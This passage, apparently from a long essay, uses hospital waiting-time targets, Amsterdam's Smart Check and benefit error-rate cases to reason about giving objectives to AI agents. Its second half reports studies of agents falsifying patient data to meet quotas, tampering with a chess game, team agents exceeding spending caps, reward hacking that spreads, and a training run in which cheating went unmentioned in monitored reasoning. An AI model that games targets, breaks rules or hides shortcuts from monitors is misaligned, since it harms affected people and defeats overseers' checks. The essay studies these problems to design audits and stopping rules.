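Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, went some way towards settling this by comparing England with Scotland before and after the policy. If E and S are the shares of people on the English and Scottish lists who had waited longer than a given time, the estimated effect is

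δ = (E after − E before) − (S after − S before).

For example, if the English share fell from 30% to 26% while the Scottish share rose from 20% to 22%, δ would be −6 percentage points. Subtracting the Scottish change removes anything that affected both countries equally.

The researchers estimated that the policy cut the share waiting over six months by six to nine percentage points. The lower estimate is a fall of about 20% from the 1997 level. The corresponding falls were about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year.

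Part of this evidence came from hospital discharge records, which also showed a fall. Neither government used these records to check whether hospitals had met their targets, so managers had less reason to falsify them. Scotland's published figures, however, made its performance look better than it was, even though Scotland did not have England's penalties. The figures excluded patients who had deferred treatment or fell into certain other categories, about 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002.

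The comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the threats to managers' jobs or the publication of results. Health spending and staffing also increased. Adjusting for staff numbers reduced the estimated effect but did not eliminate it.

In a follow-up study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) tested whether hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other patients. They found that average waits fell by 13 days, with no apparent reduction in emergency care and no sign of worse care overall. Hospitals manipulated their lists by suspending or removing some people, but the researchers found no evidence that this harmed patients' health. These findings are compatible with what happened to the eye patients, because national averages can easily hide a disaster in one department.

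In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied the four-hour target for emergency departments and found a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before the deadline. They estimated what waiting times would have been without the target, then compared patients' treatment and survival. The target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average. It also distorted medical decisions, because doctors ordered more tests and admitted some patients to a ward apparently just to meet the deadline.

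Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. The reduction was greatest for patients whose waits shortened most and did not depend much on how many extra patients doctors admitted, which suggests that faster care saved lives. The method assumes that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise similar to the rest, and the researchers found little difference in the characteristics they could check. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* translates the results into about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

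Gaming therefore does not prove that a target has failed. The hospital targets had an important advantage over most of the benefit targets because a long wait is itself bad for the patient, so a manager who honestly shortens it has helped someone. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argues for keeping the four-hour limit on these grounds. But a benefits manager who honestly reduces payments may have removed either a fraudster or an eligible family, and both count equally in a savings figure.

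Resources probably mattered too. The NHS pursued its early targets while its budget was growing, whereas the IRS and several SNAP agencies have had to reduce errors with fewer staff. The King's Fund (2019), a health think tank, listed later NHS targets on emergency waits, waiting lists and financial balance that hospitals had missed or the government had deferred. It urged the government to stop setting targets that the service could not realistically meet.

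### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An agency can also consider harm to claimants from the start and still build a poor system. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. At the time, more than half of its investigations found nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's aims as fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), but needless investigations counted against the model.

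The city took precautions that most of the other cases lacked. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, excluding nationality, gender and age. The model could not refuse anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, explains that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the decision.

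The city first ran the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows how it treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

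The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear a similar burden of needless investigations.

To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigation. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

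In 2023 the city tried the revised model on almost 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

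There is no sign that the expected savings caused the failure. The training data is a more likely cause. More than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably learned to greatly overestimate how common problems were. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but offers no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. The city also admitted that its staff had relied on subjective judgement to label the past cases.

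Counting the harm let Amsterdam discover within months that Smart Check did not work. Cnaf, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam could still have stopped sooner. In March 2022, a council that included welfare recipients asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

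The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

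## What the cases imply for giving objectives to capable AI systems

In these cases, people looked for ways to meet the targets, and the software mostly carried out what they had chosen. Most of the systems followed fixed rules or ranked files for officials. The cases are therefore direct evidence about how organisations behave under pressure, but much weaker evidence about how an AI system would behave in their place.

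The cases show what a badly chosen target allows. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems with writing contracts. Neither AI designers nor contract writers can spell out everything they want, so both rely on a partial description, such as a bonus clause or a reward function (the score an AI system is trained to raise). A loophole in the SNAP formula exists whether a state official or an AI agent is trying to lower the error rate. Whether an AI agent would use it is a separate question that experiments can partly answer.

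### When the agent finds the means

An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as reading files, sending letters and changing records, and that chooses each step based on the last. A state could give an agent access to its case system and tell it to bring the SNAP error rate below 6%, but the tools that states have described so far only flag cases for staff.

In the earlier example of 100 households, the agent could satisfy the instruction either by paying six hard cases correctly or by denying them. An agent that searched further would find that denying those six and overpaying the 80 easy cases by $58 each gives an error rate of 5.1% (1,680/32,840), lower than the 5.6% from honestly paying the six correctly. Denying all 20 hard cases would reduce the error rate to zero.

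Officials needed other people's help to set up a scheme like Robodebt, which took nine months to reach Cabinet and left written objections on record. An AI agent could choose a method in minutes without persuading anyone. It could also use a different method for each household, which would leave a court with no single rule to strike down.

AI systems also have some advantages over a government department. A developer can run the same agent through thousands of simulated cases before it handles a real one, keep a record of every action it takes, and train it to refuse unlawful methods.

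An agent given a numerical target only in its instructions may refuse to use bad methods to meet it, because of what it learned earlier in training. But if the number is also the training reward, training strengthens any behavior that raises it, including methods nobody foresaw. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers intended.

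### Why a partial measure can do harm

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a reward for one task can damage another. In their model, an employer pays a worker partly according to a noisy measure of the work, and the worker decides how to divide effort between tasks. Suppose the employer can measure only one of two tasks. If the worker does some of both and doesn't mind financial risk, the best reward per unit of measured work is

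α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

For example, an extra hour spent looking for overpayments might be worth $100 to a funder, and an hour spent helping applicants prove their eligibility might be worth $80. If staff give up half an hour of help for each extra hour of searching, the best bonus for searching is $60 an hour. If they give up an hour and a half, the formula gives −$20, so the funder should not reward searching at all.

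Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that paying no bonus can be best even when one task is easy to measure. In their example, a client can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the care taken, and the work is worthless without care. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to put reasonable effort into both. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from care.

This result depends on the worker's willingness to do some unrewarded work. Virginia's SNAP reviewers, who objected to hiding errors, cared about more than their appraisals. An AI agent has a similar willingness only if its training gave it one. Effort is also less scarce for software that can run in many copies, so it may not need to neglect one task to do another. But refusing a hard case directly lowers the measured error rate, so wrongful denials are more than a form of neglect.

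*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade. A person values several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the system keeps raising its objective regardless of the effect on the omitted attributes.

As a small example with invented units, let x be payment accuracy and y be access to benefits. Resources fix x + y at zero. Society's loss is e^(−x) + e^(−y), and the agent's objective is x alone.

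| Accuracy (x) | Access (y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | −4 | 54.6 |

At first the agent does a lot of good, because accuracy was poor and access was generous. Then it undoes the gain, and the loss grows without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any incomplete objective of this kind if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, a law that kept access from falling below zero would stop the agent at the best row in the table.

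Real benefits do not strictly meet the second condition, because the harm can grow only until the agency has refused every household. The theorem also concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, so a target can still do good for years, as England's hospital waiting-time targets apparently did.

The harm from over-optimisation also depends on the size and frequency of the gaps between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large gaps, though rare, are not rare enough. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule could produce large gaps because it could turn a €300 shortfall into a €14,400 demand that would look like a saving.

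### Four ways a measure stops working

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure breaks its link to the goal. The table matches each to one of the benefit cases.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best scores also chooses luck | Some states fall below 6% in SNAP because of sampling error |
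| Extremal | A link that held in ordinary cases fails outside them | Australia extended income averaging from a last resort to a backlog of 866,857 mismatches |
| Causal | The regulator changes the measure without changing the goal | USDA raised the SNAP tolerance to $50 in 2012, which helped produce a record low error rate |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims works on the measure | States competing for bonuses hid SNAP errors from federal reviewers |

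The regressional kind is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but it is fairly mild because a statistician can estimate how much of a good score is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in building AI agents, describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up. A pilot may therefore look fine but reveal little about what a stronger optimiser would do.

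The Dutch savings target does not fit any of the four kinds, which all involve a measure that tracked its goal until someone optimised it. The target was never a good measure, because it counted a wrongful refusal as a success from its first day.

### Agents under pressure to reach a number

Experiments since 2025 show that many AI agents will break a stated rule to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, by Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), is the closest to the benefit cases. It tested 12 models on 40 simulated office tasks, each with rules to follow, a performance target and a loophole. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database held 55 patients, but only 30 qualified because the other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, above the cut-off of 10.0. One model, Minimax-M2.7,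 treated these results as probable data entry errors and overwrote all 25 with passing values.

Each task had two versions, one that required the agent to achieve the result, as a quota would, and one that only made clear that the result was desirable. The table shows the share of runs with deliberate violations for five of the models.

| Model | Result desirable | Result ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
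| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Orders produced more violations than the softer wording in eight of the 12 models, but nine of the 12 still broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs under the softer wording. Calling a number an expectation instead of a quota may therefore give less protection than Dutch ministers supposed. Some models also described their own conduct as unethical when researchers asked about it afterwards, so ignorance of the rules does not explain all the violations.

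The researchers built the loopholes into the tasks, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. Other AI models judged the runs, though at least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of them. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record shows that a model can pass such a test, and newer models may do better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

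A team of agents can break a rule even if every agent obeys its own limits. *EAIR* (2026) tested simulated customer service teams that could pay compensation. Each agent could approve up to $20 alone, and the team had a cap of $40 a quarter. Across ten models, the teams broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents' individually permitted payments added up to more than the cap. The share of runs with this kind of violation rose from 70% under mild pressure to 87% under strong pressure, but the teams did not meet their service target more often. A benefit agency could run into the same problem if each request for documents were reasonable but the requests together drove a family away.

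Models seem to cheat most often when honest work is failing. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult programming tasks, and nearly every model sometimes searched for an existing answer instead of working one out. They rarely did this on easy problems.

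*Breaking Bad* (2026) offers evidence about why models cheat. It used 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger as a model's failures accumulated. Strengthening the pattern in a Qwen model made the model cheat more, and weakening it moderately kept the model trying honest fixes for longer. Weakening it too much also ended the cheating, but only because the model stopped detecting its failures.

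Funders may set targets that cannot be met honestly. Human Services expected A$1.2 billion from files that probably did not contain that much real debt. An AI agent given such a target is in much the same position as a model asked to beat an unbeatable chess program.

Minor cheating can also spread to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a number puzzle went on to cheat on ordinary programming problems. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on tricks that did little harm raised the rate of successful cheating on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes it easier for cheating to spread.

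### When training penalises the record of an error

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of an incident that resembles the falsified SNAP reviews. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

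According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

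If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 openly discussed) became 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 openly discussed). Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent ones quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

USDA also rewarded states for reporting fewer errors, and states learned to report fewer. But the cases differ in at least three ways. First, state managers knew what they were doing and pressured reluctant staff, whereas Google's figures do not show that the model intended to hide anything. Training may have favoured whatever wording escaped the penalty. Second, SNAP reviewers hid mistakes that other people had made, while the model wrote the record of its own work. Third, Google could compare the run with a similar one,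 so it has much better evidence of the cause than USDA's auditors had.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such results follow from the incentives. In simplified form, if breaking a rule earns an extra reward G, and a monitor catches the violation with probability q and imposes a penalty F, training favours the violation whenever G > qF. Suppose G is 10 and F is 50. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 12.5, so training favours obeying the rule. If further training makes the agent better at avoiding the monitor and the chance falls to 15%, the expected penalty is 7.5 and training favours breaking the rule. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. A better monitor raises q, but Baum regards this as a contest in which developers might not be able to tolerate even one loss.

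### Repairing the error rate

Some of the SNAP formula's loopholes are easy to close in principle. A revised error rate would count a wrongful denial as an error equal to the full benefit the household was due, drop the $58 tolerance, and divide by what households should have received instead of what the state paid. In the 100-household example, the denominator would then always be $30,000.

| What the state does | Original rate | Repaired rate |
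|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Pays six hard cases correctly | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Denies six hard cases | 5.96% | 11.6% |
| Denies all 20 hard cases | 0% | 20.0% |
| Overpays all 80 easy cases by $58 | 6.9% | 23.5% |
| Denies six hard cases and overpays 80 easy ones | 5.1% | 27.1% |

Denying the six hard cases leaves $1,680 of errors among the other 14 and adds six denials of $300 each, for a total of $3,480, or 11.6%. Overpaying the 80 easy cases adds $4,640 to the original $2,400, for a rate of 23.5%. Honest work is now the only change in the table that lowers the rate.

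The repair depends on reviewers finding the denials. If the six hard households give up before they finish applying, there may be no denial to sample. Reviewers would then count $1,680 of errors against $28,200 of entitlements and report 5.96%, as before. An agent trying to lower the repaired rate would have a reason to discourage applications instead of refusing them. To close this gap, reviewers would have to look for eligible people who never applied. That is slow and expensive, and they might not be able to establish what those people were due.

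The repaired rate also treats a dollar wrongly withheld as no worse than a dollar wrongly paid. Suppose a household is eligible with probability p, and the funder considers a wrongful denial w times as bad as an equal payment to an ineligible household. Refusing has the lower expected cost when wp is less than 1 − p, or

p < 1/(1 + w).

Let w be how bad a wrongful denial is relative to a wrongful payment. If the two are equally bad, the agency should refuse anyone who is less than 50% likely to be eligible. If a wrongful denial is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Statistical methods can't determine w, because it depends on how much a legislature thinks hunger matters compared with wasted money. Leaving denials out of the measure sets w to zero without anyone having to defend that choice.

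Measuring wrongful denials as well as payment errors does little if only payment errors affect an agency's budget. SNAP has a separate measure for denials, but several states still falsified their payment reviews. A better-designed error rate would be just as easy to falsify if state employees still calculated it.

### Rules that no score can outweigh

Another approach is to leave the objective incomplete but forbid certain ways of pursuing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives" when performance is hard to assess. Eckersley (2019) goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that neither AI systems nor rigid bureaucracies should use strict mathematical objectives for high-stakes decisions about people's lives. An agency cannot always avoid numerical targets, but it can forbid unlawful ways of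 meeting them, however much money they would save.

Robodebt shows the risk of relying on the law alone. Australian law already required officials to calculate benefits from fortnightly earnings, but they kept using averaged annual income for years. AI agents also drop rules that exist only as instructions. In preliminary travel-planning tests, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents less likely to follow a user's explicit requirements, even when nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

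Limits work better when the agent has no power to break them. A payment system could reject any transfer that takes a team over its cap. A benefits system could refuse to record a fraud finding or start collecting a debt until an authorised person had signed it. That would have stopped Michigan's software from accusing people overnight, but it might not have prevented wrong accusations. The state later overturned 44% of the findings that involved staff.

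Such controls are limited because software can enforce only what it can check. It can check whether somebody asked for a payslip, but not whether the request was reasonable. A more capable agent may find more lawful-looking ways to wear a claimant down.

### Audits, appeals and stopping rules

An audit is more informative if the system was never trained on what the audit measures. England's hospital discharge records were useful for a similar reason, because no target depended on them. For an AI agent handling benefits, the obvious audit is an independent check of a random sample of refusals.

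Even a small audit can reveal a common problem. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. This assumes reviewers recognise wrongful refusals. Estimating the rate precisely would take many more cases.

Audit results must stay out of training, or the audit becomes another target. The audit can also become a target if money depends on it, so it is risky to base an agency's funding on the same audit that checks whether the funding formula works. A capable agent may also recognise that an audit is possible. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, has published a model's reasoning about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects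 it is being tested, so reviewers need to check real decisions too.

Appeals can uncover mistakes that no auditor thought to look for, because the claimant knows things that are not in the file. To work well, an appeal needs to suspend collection, give the claimant the evidence, and be decided by someone whose budget does not depend on the result. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should also look for other people with the same problem. Human Services did not do this under Robodebt.

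Many people with a valid case never appeal, and automation can overwhelm the people who hear appeals. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 letters a week, a 5% appeal rate would bring 1,000 cases a week. A low number of appeals is also a poor objective for an agent, because the agent could achieve it by sending confusing letters as easily as by making correct decisions.

A stopping rule sets out in advance what will halt the system and who has the authority to halt it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who regularly reviews the state of the world can change the objective or switch the system off before its gains turn into losses. This works if the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and pursues the things that matter most at that moment. If the system might waste resources, the only guarantee against loss is to switch it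 off at once.

The person in the model also sees everything that matters, including what the objective omits, whereas managers in the benefit cases mostly saw savings or error rates. A useful stopping rule would therefore depend on the independent audit, for example by halting refusals if reviewers find more than six wrongful ones in a random sample of 300. If 1% of all refusals were wrongful, this rule would cause a false alarm only about 3% of the time, and if 5% were, it would almost always halt the system.

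The faster a faulty system runs, the more people it affects before an audit can find the fault. If an audit took three months, Robodebt would have sent about 260,000 letters before the results came in. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, staff would have handled about 5,000 in that time. An agency could start at the slower pace and speed up only after each audit.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a pilot because the city had decided what would count as failure and did not depend on the savings. Australia had already counted Robodebt's savings in its Budget. A funder that wants a stopping rule to work should keep the expected savings out of its forecasts until the audits are complete. The AI agent should have no control over the audit, the failure threshold or the off switch, because tampering with any of them could be an easier way to protect its score than making correct decisions.
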